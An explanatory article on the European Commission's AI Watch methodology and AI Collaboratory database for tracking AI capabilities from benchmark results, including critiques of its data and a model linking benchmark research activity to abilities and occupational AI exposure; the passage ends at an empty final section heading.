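# The European Commission's AI Watch methodology and AI Collaboratory for tracking AI progress

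## Why the Commission wanted to track AI abilities, and the method it adopted

AI Watch was a European Commission service that monitored the development, uptake and impact of artificial intelligence (AI) in Europe from December 2018 to 2022. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, ran it with DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy. Most of its work concerned companies, investment and government policy, but one strand examined what AI systems could do and how quickly that was changing. For this strand, the JRC worked with José Hernández-Orallo, a specialist in AI evaluation at the Universitat Politècnica de València. In 2020 they published a method centred on a database called the AI Collaboratory.

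*AI Watch 2019 Activity Report* (Desruelle, Delipetrev and colleagues, 2020) credits officials at DG CONNECT with the original idea, in 2018, for a European AI observatory. A steering group of Member State representatives guided the work from 2019 on. AI Watch's nine main activities ranged from market shares in robotics to AI in public services, and Emilia Gómez of the JRC led the one on the evolution of AI technology. AI Watch no longer exists in that form. The European Commission now presents it, on its *AI Watch* project page, as the precursor of the Scientific AI Hub, where the JRC gathers its current AI research.

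### The policy origin

In April 2018 the European Commission published its AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*. The strategy aimed to raise industrial capacity and the uptake of AI, prepare for social and economic change, and secure an ethical and legal framework. In a short passage on monitoring near the end, the Commission wrote that many debates about AI rested on "opinions, hearsay and assumptions". It promised to track the uptake of AI and shifts in industry and the labour market. It would also benchmark the technical capabilities of AI components and systems, to give policymakers and the public a realistic idea of the state of the technology.

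A footnote in the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which the Commission and the Member States published on 7 December 2018, assigns AI Watch to monitor AI-related developments and build indexes covering every dimension relevant to policy. The footnote does not mention capabilities, so the mandate for measuring what AI can do comes from the April strategy. *AI Watch* (Annoni, 2019), a slide presentation by the head of the responsible JRC unit, presents the passages from both documents, followed by a list of eight tasks for 2019 to 2021, one of which covers the evolution of AI technology. Annoni acknowledged three difficulties: AI had no universal definition, about 400 reports on it were coming out each year, and no official statistics fitted the purpose.

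### From task scores to abilities

*Methodology to Monitor the Evolution of AI Technologies* (Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Gómez, 2020) sets out how the JRC proposed to measure AI progress. It starts from how AI researchers measure their own progress. An AI task is a type of problem given to AI systems, such as image classification or machine translation. A benchmark is a fixed test of such tasks, usually a dataset or a simulated environment with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare their systems.

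A benchmark score is evidence about only one test under one set of conditions. The authors observe that after a team has solved a task, other researchers find it hard to tell whether the result would hold with different data, domain knowledge, noise levels, software libraries, computing power, or even a different team. Many record scores had required massive amounts of data and computation, or heavy specialisation to the test. The authors therefore believed that policymakers had no way of assessing what AI systems could do, however many records they read about.

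*The Facets of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 conference paper by Martínez-Plumed, Loe and colleagues, illustrates this with systems that navigate buildings. The task might be to get from the entrance to a given room, and a benchmark might score each system by the share of trips it completes in one fixed building. If engineers build *n* different systems for *n* different buildings, every score can be excellent and we would still not say that AI is good at navigation, because each system is a narrow solution for one building. Even a single successful system may rely on sensors around the building and on the devices of the people inside, which makes it unclear whose skill the score reflects. Success in a simulated building also differs from success in a real one.

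Navigation in the general sense is an ability, a broad capacity that many different tasks draw on. *Tracking AI*, a short paper by Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Gómez for the 2020 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, asks whether a good result in one task can be extrapolated to another. Psychologists answer the same question about people by inferring an ability that they never observe directly. The paper cites item response theory, a family of statistical models in which each test taker has an ability, and each test item has a difficulty and a discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong test takers from weak ones. The same models could in principle connect AI systems and AI tasks, with the systems as test takers and the tasks as items. The paper concedes that AI researchers did not yet have the tools or data to do this.

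Abilities also stay relevant longer than tasks. The facets paper drew on two decades of papers from two leading AI conferences and on AITopics, an archive of news, papers and other documents about AI going back about fifty years. Chess was prominent in the archive in the 1980s and 1990s and faded after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Poker and robot football received attention for shorter periods. Any list of tasks will go out of date, whereas perception, learning and planning have been part of the field throughout. The paper's nine "facets" were intended to describe AI in a more durable way. Each is a scale or an area between named poles, for example from specific to general systems, or between academia, industry, government and independent actors. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found a drift towards specific systems and a shift towards industry, mostly from academia. They warned against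 using such trends for forecasts, since some had peaked and others moved in cycles.

A third reason to track abilities is that they allow comparison with humans and other animals, which matters to anyone studying the effect of AI on jobs. An ability such as visual processing might map onto an occupation, while scores on a dataset of labelled photographs have no obvious connection to one. AI Watch similarly said on its website that measuring systems on narrow tasks is fairly easy, and that it wanted to go further and relate those results to more general AI.

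The argument against relying on single benchmarks seems to us hard to resist, but the proposed alternative has its own difficulties. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues stress that there is no single correct hierarchy of abilities, and they expect the hierarchies to change as the understanding of intelligence does. Somebody has to decide which benchmark counts as evidence of which ability, and the findings will depend partly on that decision. Showing that a system has an ability also requires its results on many tasks, which a leaderboard for one benchmark cannot supply. The JRC work went on to use a list of 14 abilities. Hernández-Orallo's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a later chapter for the OECD, also presents 14, treating them as clusters that may be separate enough for a system to be strong in one and weak in another.

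### The costs that a score leaves out

The method had another root in work on what AI progress costs. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, complained that researchers plotted performance over time and left out what they had spent to get it. The paper counts eight kinds of resource: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human effort, computation, network facilities and calendar time. In the simplest case the usefulness *U* of a system to a given user is

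*U* = *B*(ψ) − Σ *C*ₓ(*r*ₓ)

where ψ is the system's performance, *B*(ψ) the benefit the user draws from it, *r*ₓ the amount of resource *x* it consumes, and *C*ₓ(*r*ₓ) the cost of that amount. Users differ in these functions. A large technology company may gladly pay for a great deal more computation to get a modest gain, and a start-up may find the same advance worthless.

No single ranking will therefore suit everyone, so the methodology uses the Pareto front instead. A system is on the front if no other system is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Matching an old score with a tenth of the data would therefore count as an advance, even without raising the top score.

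Their first case was the series of game-playing systems from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which they compared on playing strength, computation and reliance on human play. AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the early AlphaGo Fan, used less computation and learned Go without data from human games, so AlphaGo Fan dropped off the front, leaving AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero was not on the front, although many people regarded it as a breakthrough. The paper explains that the three dimensions did not capture AlphaZero's generality, meaning its ability to master chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

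General systems can also be cheaper per user. Suppose a system costs *C* to develop and *C*ⱼ to adapt for user *j*. Serving *n* users costs *C* + *C*₁ + … + *C*ₙ, and as *n* grows, the average cost per user approaches the average cost of adaptation. With enough users, it pays to spend more at the start on a system that needs little adapting. The same argument applies to the navigation example, where every new building called for a new system.

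In the second case, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues checked which resources researchers had reported for 20 systems that played Atari video games. None of the entries gave the hardware, and most gave only partial information about the computation, so the team had to estimate computing time roughly from the type of method or from later papers. The accuracy of their Atari front depends on those estimates. Any database that relies on published results will have the same gaps.

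### Why the existing trackers did not suffice

In medicine and engineering, researchers keep catalogues that compare treatments or building procedures and record when each one works and its costs and risks. *Tracking AI* gives eight possible reasons why AI had nothing comparable, several of which concern measurement. Researchers lacked criteria for how specific or general a system is, and they were not open about the resources they used. Newer training methods had made evaluation more complex, for instance when a system learns by trial and error and its training overlaps with its test. People confused repeating an experiment exactly with showing that a technique works under varied conditions. Nobody had a proper classification of benchmarks by the capabilities they test.

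The remaining reasons concern how to interpret results. It was unclear whether the dominance of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was narrowing the range of research, and whether AI was becoming more or less like natural intelligence. Too little data connected AI progress to the needs of the labour market. There was also limited understanding of how far a research result was from a usable service. Engineers express this distance in technology readiness levels (TRLs), a nine-step scale from basic principles to proven use in real operation. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give each reason about a line and do not rank them. A database of scores could help with some of these problems, such as the classification of benchmarks, but could do little about resources that researchers never disclose.

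Others had already tried to track AI progress. The paper lists eight such efforts, including Papers with Code, a large open repository of machine-learning papers and their results; a collection of AI metrics by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation; OpenML, a platform for sharing datasets and experiments; and the annual AI Index report. According to the paper, such projects cover only parts of AI, are not fully integrated, have been discontinued or lack the support of a stable institution, or aim to improve AI research rather than understand it. The paper does not specify which faults apply to which projects, though some are easy to guess. NLP-Progress, for example, covers only language processing.

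They relied on the Commission for continuity, writing that being part of AI Watch would ensure the AI Collaboratory's stability. AI Watch lasted about four years, so this was a weaker guarantee than it must have looked in 2020.

### The three-part method

The methodology report proposed a three-part plan. In the abstract, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues describe it as an internal AI Watch report, still to be agreed, for future work under an administrative arrangement between the JRC and DG CONNECT. The published version also carries the JRC's usual notice that its scientific output does not imply a policy position of the Commission.

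To collect evaluation results, the JRC team planned to check repositories of benchmarks and competitions regularly, look for new AI tasks, and track the participants, algorithms and scores for each. From this it would compute yearly figures on performance, on costs where researchers had supplied them, and on the amount of activity in each area, such as the number of publications. The main sources were to be Papers with Code, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's collection and OpenML, so the new tracker would depend heavily on existing ones. Papers with Code was especially convenient because it updated its data files weekly and its licence allowed reuse. The team would download the data or extract it from web pages, then clean it and fit it to the structure of the AI Collaboratory. It promised to deliver the database and update it every year.

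Experts would then interpret the data by analysing trends and challenges, placing technologies on the TRL scale (which the JRC later did), and detecting breakthroughs and changes of paradigm. Their assessment was to result in a yearly report on the evolution of AI. This step is the least detailed part of the plan, even though it was supposed to produce most of what a policymaker would want to read. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues describe it in three bullet points, and give no rule for what counts as a breakthrough and no procedure for settling disagreements between experts.

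To build a community, the team planned to form a strategic collaboration with Hernández-Orallo's group in Valencia, contact the European research networks CLAIRE and ELLIS, and hold two workshops a year. One would take place alongside a major AI conference and cover evaluation in general, including replicability, fairness and safety. The first of these was planned for June 2020 in Santiago de Compostela. The other would meet at the JRC, starting in autumn 2020, and work directly with the AI Collaboratory. Participants would use their expert judgement to draw qualitative conclusions from the data and suggest improvements, after which the team would update the database and publish the annual report. The yearly cycle therefore depended on researchers attending and contributing. The team recognised the risk, noting that many initiatives of this kind fail to gain enough momentum, funding or popularity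 and soon end.

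## How the AI Collaboratory stores and compares results

The AI Collaboratory was supposed to turn published benchmark scores into records that anyone could search, group and plot against others. For example, a research team might report that its new neural network correctly classifies 96.5% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats, ships and lorries. The team, or somebody who has read its paper, enters the score on Papers with Code. The score is then public, but a policy analyst can do little with it until it is in a form that can be searched and compared.

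### Collecting and cleaning a score

How results were imported into the database depended on the repository. Papers with Code published its evaluation tables as data files, which the JRC could download whole. The Electronic Frontier Foundation kept its collection on the code-sharing site GitHub in a notebook, a document that combines text and program code. OpenML offered functions in several programming languages that let a researcher's program request the data directly. For sites that offered none of these options, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues planned to use web scraping, in which a program extracts the figures from web pages.

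Papers with Code itself gathered results from NLP-Progress, the leaderboards of two Stanford language benchmarks, and Cityscapes, which ranks systems that label the contents of street scenes. A score could therefore be copied more than once before it reached the AI Collaboratory, along with any copying errors. The JRC team also listed smaller sources that it might add later, including the ratings of the Swedish Chess Computer Association and the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition with tests borrowed from research on animal cognition.

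Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give no rules for the next step, cleaning the data. One contributor might enter our image score as an accuracy of 96.5% and another as an error rate of 3.5%. Two entries might use the same dataset and metric but still not be comparable because one model had trained on millions of extra photographs. Such problems have continued since AI Watch ended. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes a ranking that its developers extract automatically from papers on learning from networks of linked items. They acknowledge that they may merge results from different test procedures, and that even people find it hard to tell whether two results are compatible. Their safeguards include requiring the same metric, checking for outliers and excluding some results by hand.

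### Who, what and how

A clean score enters the database as a "fact", and three dimensions describe it. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues call them the who (the AI system), the what (the AI task or benchmark) and the how (the testing apparatus). Our score might look like this, though the entries are our own illustration:

| Part of the record | Entry | Groups it could belong to |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The new neural network | Image-processing networks; systems from the same laboratory |
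| What | CIFAR-10 | Image classification; computer vision |
| How | Standard test images, no extra training data | Results obtained under the same conditions |
| Fact | 96.5% accuracy | |

The records draw on three stores, which correspond roughly to the subjects, instruments and results of a psychological experiment. An inventory of systems lists their characteristics and the families they belong to. A catalogue of tests covers benchmarks and competitions, what each one measures, and which kinds of system can take it. A repository of results records what happened when a system took a test. The designers wanted the inventory to cover past and future AI systems, hybrids and collectives, and eventually natural intelligence as well, so that a person or an animal could in principle be entered in the "who" field.

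A system or test can belong to several groups, and each group can have many members. A user might group systems by technique on one occasion and by laboratory on another. Benchmarks can form clusters by their characteristics or goals, and the clusters can form abilities. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues allowed several hierarchies because they regarded no single one as correct. A researcher who disagrees with a grouping can create another without changing the scores. However, if a benchmark is under two headings, a simple count by heading will include its results twice.

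On 25 November 2019 the database held 1,800 systems, 581 tasks and 6,720 results, or fewer than four results per system and about twelve per task. A complete table of every system on every task would have more than a million cells, so the results could fill at most 0.65% of it. Most of the gaps are unavoidable because many tasks don't apply to a given system, such as translation for a chess program, but the gaps matter a good deal for any attempt to infer abilities.

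### Inferring ability from a table of results

Item response theory, which the JRC team cited as a way of connecting systems with tasks, estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the items together. For items that are either right or wrong, a standard version gives the probability *P* that a system answers an item correctly as

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the system's ability, *b* the item's difficulty and *a* its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the system has an even chance. Take two systems and two images, all with *a* = 1:

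| | Image 1 (*b* = −1) | Image 2 (*b* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| System A (*θ* = 0) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| System B (*θ* = 2) | 0.95 | 0.73 |

If image 2 had a discrimination of 3 instead, the probabilities for it would be 0.05 for system A and 0.95 for system B. A single answer would then be much stronger evidence of which system was better.

Researchers don't know the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so they start from a table of right and wrong answers and look for the values that make those answers most probable. Suppose that system A gets image 1 right and image 2 wrong, while system B gets both right. With the values in the table above, the probability of these results is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.95 × 0.73, or about 0.37. If we swap the two difficulties, it drops to about 0.05, which is evidence that image 2 is harder. A fitting program searches for the most probable values in a similar way, with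 many more systems and items. Systems can then be compared even if they took different tests, because getting half the answers right on hard images implies more ability than getting half right on easy ones.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues cite the theory as an inspiration for the prototype but do not describe applying it. Neither their conference paper nor the methodology report gives an estimated ability or difficulty for anything in the database.

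We suspect that they would have struggled to produce one from leaderboard data. A leaderboard gives the share of test images that a network classified correctly, but not which ones. Researchers could treat each benchmark as one large item and use a version of the model for continuous scores, but the gaps in the table would then be a problem. The formula depends only on the difference between *θ* and *b*. If the image classifiers and the translation systems have no test in common, we can add 10 to every ability and every difficulty on the image side and the model will fit equally well, so we couldn't tell from the data whether a given classifier was more able than a given translator.

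### What a user saw

The methodology report shows two screens of the prototype. On one, the user picks from the dimensions and hierarchies in a panel on the left, and a chart plots the results of different systems on all the benchmarks for the chosen AI task, which in the example is image classification. Our score would appear there next to results on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, and Omniglot, which has characters from many alphabets. The plotted results use different metrics, so the heights of two points can be compared only if both use the same metric.

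The other screen shows one benchmark over time and marks the best systems and the Pareto frontier, the results that no other result improves on in one dimension without being worse in another. If the dimensions are date and score, with earlier counting as better, the frontier is the series of record scores. Our network would be on it only if no team had already reached 96.5%. The report's caption mentions progress over time but not the resources systems use, which were the main reason the group used Pareto fronts in its earlier work. On a chart of dates and scores alone, a network that equalled the record with a tenth of the computation would not be on the frontier.

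### What benchmark records can show

*Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021) shows what such data can be used for. The researchers connected around 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks to the papers behind them. They then looked for links between researchers and institutions beyond ordinary co-authorship, and tested hypotheses about how these communities react to their own achievements and those of others. They examined activity, jumps in performance and efficiency.

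Communities that mixed several institutions, combined universities with companies and worked on a benchmark for a long time were more likely to improve on the best result. AI Watch's *AI research* (2021), a news item about the study, adds that a community was also more likely to succeed if it included a technology giant such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook. These companies have more computing power and staff than most universities, so the advantage may come from their resources as much as from collaboration. AI Watch also warned, based on the study, that very quick progress on a benchmark may mean that researchers are fitting their systems to the test, with less benefit for the real problem it represents. Its main conclusion was that a breakthrough should be judged on several dimensions, not only on whether a system beats the previous score.

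Martínez-Plumed and colleagues state that their findings cannot be extrapolated beyond the benchmarks they selected. Those benchmarks had about 80 results each, compared with an average of twelve per task in the AI Collaboratory.

The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as part of AI Watch, and two of the three people who wrote the AI Collaboratory methodology were on the team. However, its data came from Papers with Code, according to the abstract, and neither the abstract nor the AI Watch news item mentions the AI Collaboratory. The study supports the idea of recording who achieved a result as well as the result itself, but it is weaker evidence that researchers needed a separate database to do so.

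*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) used the same source on a larger scale, covering 3,765 benchmarks for vision and language. (An abstract that seems to describe an earlier version gives the number as 1,688.) It found that many benchmarks soon approached their ceiling, while many others never came into wide use. Only 51% had results from three or more dates, about the minimum needed to identify a trend.

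### Different units and missing losers

Averaging scores across benchmarks is not a meaningful way to measure the progress of AI as a whole when one score is a percentage of images, another a chess rating and a third an error rate. Many more units are in use. *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks* (Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) describes the resource that organises the data used in Ott's study, which has 1,995 properties for performance metrics. While working with this resource, Ott and colleagues found 87 metrics for which errors in the data made a higher number appear to mean a better result on some benchmarks and a worse one on others. They had to correct these by hand.

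Even two percentages may not be comparable. On a test with two equally common answers, guessing gives 50%, so a score of 60% is poor, whereas the same score with a thousand categories might be very good. The top of the scale is uncertain too, since mislabelled test images can put 100% out of reach. Ott and colleagues thought that the best solution would be to set a floor and a ceiling for every benchmark by hand, but the data for this rarely exist. They measured each new record by its share of the total improvement so far:

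*r*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ₋₁) / (*M* − *A*)

where *R*ᵢ is the new record, *R*ᵢ₋₁ the one before it, *A* the first result on the benchmark and *M* the latest record. If the records on a benchmark are 60, 75 and 90, each of the two steps has a value of 0.5. Records of 98.0, 98.2 and 98.4 give exactly the same values. The measure can therefore show when progress came, but not how much there was, and Ott and colleagues present their work mainly as a study of benchmarking practice.

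Pareto comparisons do not need a common unit, because they only require ranking systems on each dimension separately. However, as dimensions are added, they can rank one system above another in fewer cases. With twenty benchmarks, almost any system that is best on at least one will be on the Pareto front.

Strong results are also more likely to be published. A team whose network reaches 91% when the record is 96% has little reason to write a paper about it, and even if it does, the score may not reach a repository. Because many of the failures are missing, an ability estimate based on the remaining scores would make benchmarks look easier than they are. Some record scores are missing too. Ott and colleagues checked a random sample of 365 papers from the 7,595 that cited 20 benchmark datasets, and found that 14 reported a new record. Scaled up to the whole group, this implied about 291 papers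 with records, of which Papers with Code had captured 95, or roughly a third. Because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, we calculate that the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 55%. Ott and colleagues considered a third sufficient for studying broad trends, but a user looking for the best result on one particular benchmark may not find it.

Researchers usually compare a new method with older ones, but the scores they report for the older methods are often lower than those methods can achieve. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* reports that in 57.3% of the papers with results on a dataset called Cornell, every more elaborate method scored below the best known result for a simple type of neural network. A database that copies such comparisons without checking them against other papers will overstate the progress made by the new methods.

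### What became of Papers with Code

Papers with Code, the AI Collaboratory's most important source, no longer exists in its original form. It started in 2018 as a community project and joined Facebook AI in 2019, with a promise to remain neutral, open and free. According to the online-learning company Coursera, it shut down in July 2025. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) describes the loss as not fully recoverable. It lists among the lost material the historical benchmark tables and the links between papers and independent versions of their code, many of which third parties had contributed.

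They probably overstate the damage. Coursera notes that the data remain publicly available, and Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* includes about 2,250 rows of evaluation tables and 300,000 links between papers and code. The open licence that made Papers with Code convenient for the JRC also allowed others to save copies. However, these copies contain only past results, and a tracker of AI progress needs new ones every year.

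Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it would continue the work on its own platform. López-Moreno and colleagues explain that the replacement is narrower, because Papers with Code accepted results wherever a team had obtained them, whereas Hugging Face requires the model to be publicly available on its site and to work with the evaluation software it supports. If the team in our example kept its network private, its 96.5% could not be listed there. This is a serious restriction for a tracker, because companies do not release some of the strongest systems.

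A closer successor appeared in May 2026, when a member of Hugging Face's open-source team relaunched Papers with Code at a new address. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) reports that the site gained support for several metrics per benchmark within its first week and that it tracks the best results in areas from computer vision to AI agents. Anyone rebuilding the AI Collaboratory today could perhaps start there, but they would again be relying on a company's continued interest, which was not enough to keep the original site running.

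## How benchmark activity was linked to abilities and jobs

The JRC and Valencia researchers connected benchmarks with jobs through the cognitive abilities that both require. *Does AI Qualify for the Job?* (Martínez-Plumed, Tolan and colleagues, 2020) set out the model, and *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021) refined it and used it to rank 119 occupations. The model links 328 benchmarks to 14 abilities, and the abilities to 59 work tasks.

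The researchers linked AI benchmarks to work tasks through abilities, so they could look for effects on tasks for which nobody had yet built an AI application. For example, none of the 59 work tasks involves playing Go, but a program needs memory and planning to play it well, and many jobs require the same abilities.

### The 14 abilities

The list merges categories from human psychology, research on animal cognition and the main areas of AI. Its designers listed two abilities separately if a person, animal or machine could conceivably master one and fail at the other. They left out narrow skills such as driving, very general traits such as creativity, and personality. The last column of the table shows how many of the 328 benchmarks the team linked to each ability. If a benchmark needs several abilities, the count is divided equally among them. We rounded the figures, which come from *Measuring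 the Occupational Impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2020), the working paper behind the 2021 article.

| Ability | In plain words | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | | |
| Emotion and self-control | Reading other people's feelings and managing one's own | 7 |
| Mind modelling and social interaction | Working out what others believe and want, and dealing with them accordingly | 2 |
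| Metacognition | Knowing one's own limits and when to delegate | 0 |
| Communication | Getting a message to the right people in the right form | 10 |
| **Ideas** | | |
| Comprehension and expression | Understanding and producing texts, stories and summaries | 71 |
| Planning | Comparing sequences of actions by their consequences | 5 |
| Memory | Storing new information for later use | 5 |
| Attention and search | Picking out what matters from a stream of information | 73 |
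| Conceptualisation and learning | Generalising from examples and building on earlier knowledge | 43 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | Drawing conclusions from numbers, facts and rules | 33 |
| **Things** | | |
| Sensorimotor interaction | Perceiving and handling objects | 2 |
| Navigation | Moving oneself or objects safely from place to place | 2 |
| Visual processing | Recognising what is in an image or video | 67 |
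| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, music and other sounds | 8 |

### Why the researchers counted documents

In 2018, Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans fitted a straight line to the scores on each benchmark in the Electronic Frontier Foundation's collection to measure how fast they were rising. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues objected that the slopes are not comparable, because scores tend to jump at certain thresholds. The scores also could not be added up because they were in different units, and the record-holders were separate specialist systems that nobody knew how to combine.

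The team measured research intensity, the share of AI documents that mention a benchmark. For each year, they counted the documents in the AITopics archive that matched each benchmark and scaled the counts to add up to 100% across all benchmarks. They then averaged the shares over 2008 to 2018. Shares can be compared across benchmarks as different as a chess competition and a speech dataset, and the team could update them every year.

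The published shares make us doubt the accuracy of the counts. Go has about 17% of the total, far more than any other benchmark, yet a line fitted to its yearly share slopes slightly downwards, although DeepMind's AlphaGo made the game famous in 2016. DRIVE, a small collection of retinal photographs, has 5.0%, compared with 2.9% for ImageNet, the photograph collection that helped start the deep learning boom. RACE, a set of English reading tests released only in 2017, has 1.9%. We suspect that many of the matching documents simply contain the words "go", "drive" and "race", and neither paper describes a step to filter them out.

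### From work tasks to abilities

The information on jobs came from two surveys of workers, the European Working Conditions Survey and the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, and from O*NET, an American database of occupations. The researchers converted all the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them by occupation. This gave each of the 119 occupations an intensity for each of the 59 work tasks.

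Six annotators from sociology, psychology, computer science and economics then decided which abilities each work task needs. An ability counted only if every instance of the task inherently requires it, whether a human or a robot does the task. The annotators worked independently in two rounds and discussed the first round's results in between. Average agreement rose from 81% to 88%, and the average number of abilities per work task fell from 6.0 to 5.3.

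In the 2021 version, an ability counts as necessary if at least two of the six annotators chose it, even if the other four did not. All six thought that writing letters or e-mails needs comprehension and communication, and nobody chose anything else. Standing was assigned no abilities. Calculating prices was assigned only quantitative reasoning, because memory and metacognition had one vote each. Carrying heavy loads was assigned sensorimotor interaction and navigation, with six votes each, and attention and search, with two.

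AI specialists answered the same question for the benchmarks. The papers give no figures for how closely the specialists agreed, although their answers determine which abilities benefit from the research activity.

### The calculation

The model can be written with two vectors (lists of numbers) and two matrices (tables of numbers):

- **b** contains the research intensity of the 328 benchmarks.
- **R** has a row for each ability and a column for each benchmark. If a benchmark needs one ability, the entry is 1; if it needs two, each gets ½, and so on.
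- **U** has a row for each work task and a column for each ability, filled in the same way from the annotators' decisions.
- **t** contains the intensity of the 59 work tasks in an occupation.

The research intensity of the abilities, **a**, is then

**a** = **Rb**, or *a*ᵢ = Σⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ*b*ⱼ

Suppose, as an invented example, that a photograph benchmark accounts for 20% of the documents and requires only vision, while a robot-arm benchmark also accounts for 20% and requires vision and sensorimotor interaction equally. The remaining documents concern other abilities. Vision then gets 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and sensorimotor interaction gets 0.1.

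Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used the matrices in both directions:

**t*** = **URb** and **b*** = **R**ᵀ**U**ᵀ**t**

where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places, and a star marks a value calculated from the other side. The first product ranks work tasks by how much AI research bears on them. Inductive reasoning and reading instructions came near the top, and lifting people and keeping a steady hand near the bottom. The second starts from an occupation and ranks the benchmarks that researchers would have to concentrate on to affect it. The team considered this the main merit of the model, since a government could use it to set research priorities instead of merely predicting what would happen to jobs.

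The 2021 article prints a different formula for **a**, which adds up the entries of **R** for each ability and divides by the total, without using **b**. With that formula, an obscure dataset would count as much as ImageNet, and the result would be the same every year. But the article's text refers to the number of documents, and its chart shows intensities that change between 2008 and 2018. The working paper also gives the plain counts first, then multiplies the matrix by the benchmark intensities. The results must therefore come from the 2020 formula, **a** = **Rb**, apart from any later rescaling. The team put its data and code on GitHub.

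### Why a surgeon scores lower than a content moderator

To rank occupations, Tolan and colleagues first multiplied the intensity of each work task by its row of yes-or-no ability assignments. They averaged similar work tasks, so that eight survey questions about reading would not count eight times, and added up the results for each ability. Finally they divided by the total, which turns an occupation's needs into 14 shares, *w*₁ to *w*₁₄, that sum to 1. The AI exposure score is

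*E* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ

With the invented intensities from above:

| | Vision | Sensorimotor interaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research intensity | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Job that needs only vision | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Job that needs both equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

The researchers wanted the second job to score lower. They give the example of a surgeon and someone who classifies offensive images online. Both jobs depend heavily on vision, but better image recognition does less for the surgeon, who also has to use instruments. If the researchers had added up the needs without turning them into shares, the second job would have scored 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.40, more than the first.

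This step only partly allows for the extra effort of combining abilities, although they describe it as doing so. The score is a weighted average, so if both intensities were 0.3, both jobs would score 0.30, with no penalty for combining two abilities. The average also doesn't treat the weaker ability as a bottleneck. If a machine that can see but not operate is of little use in surgery, a score of 0.1 might be fairer than 0.20.

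### Where research and jobs diverged

Most research activity went to visual processing, attention and search, comprehension, conceptualisation, and quantitative reasoning. The shares of visual processing and of attention and search grew over the decade. There was almost no activity in social interaction or metacognition, which Tolan and colleagues suggest was because suitable benchmarks were lacking and the problems were hard. The lack of benchmarks is enough to explain the result for metacognition, because the specialists linked no benchmark to it and its intensity would have been zero however much researchers had written about it.

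Jobs had a different profile, with most needing the abilities for dealing with people and ideas far more than those for dealing with things. Visual processing hardly mattered, partly because the annotators had to judge whether a task inherently required an ability. Reading a manual, for example, does not inherently require sight, because a blind person can read one in Braille. The list of work tasks also lacked navigation and the handling of unstructured sights and sounds, which may help explain the low score for drivers.

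The team answered the title question of *Does AI Qualify for the Job?* with "not yet". The paper's appendix compares the actual research intensity of the benchmarks with the intensity that each of nine occupations would require. The rank correlations range from 0.085 for marketing professionals to 0.142 for mining and construction labourers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

These correlations probably exaggerate the mismatch. The model gives the same **b*** to any two benchmarks that need the same abilities, but their real intensities may differ a thousandfold because only one is famous. The correlation could therefore be low even if researchers had divided their effort between abilities exactly as employers would wish.

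### Which occupations came out as exposed

The 2021 scores are percentiles, so medical doctors' score of 0.714 means that they rank above roughly 71% of the occupations. To test how much the ranking depended on the annotators, Tolan and colleagues repeated it after lowering the number of votes for each ability by one standard deviation, and again after raising it by the same amount.

| Occupation | Score | With fewer votes | With more votes |
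|---|---|---|---|
| Electrotechnology engineers | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.941 |
| Secondary school teachers | 0.882 | 0.866 | 0.916 |
| General office clerks | 0.798 | 0.857 | 0.664 |
| Locomotive drivers and related workers | 0.723 | 0.966 | 0.252 |
| Medical doctors | 0.714 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| Primary school and early childhood teachers | 0.706 | 0.697 | 0.731 |
| Heavy truck and bus drivers | 0.227 | 0.303 | 0.303 |
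| Hotel and restaurant managers | 0.118 | 0.084 | 0.622 |
| Waiters and bartenders | 0.042 | 0.059 | 0.244 |
| Cleaners and helpers | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.084 |

The contrast between doctors and teachers on one side and waiters and cleaners on the other remains after these changes, but much of the middle of the ranking shifts, and the scores for locomotive drivers and hotel managers are close to useless. Some results are odd even without the changes. For example, farmers who raise both crops and animals score 0.866, well above doctors.

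Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed, mostly through abilities that deal with ideas. This result stood out because earlier waves of automation had affected doctors and teachers less. The researchers stressed that exposure does not mean replacement, and thought AI was more likely to help people in these occupations. That could widen income inequality by making well-paid workers more productive, whereas replacing them might reduce it.

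### How well the scores agreed with other measures

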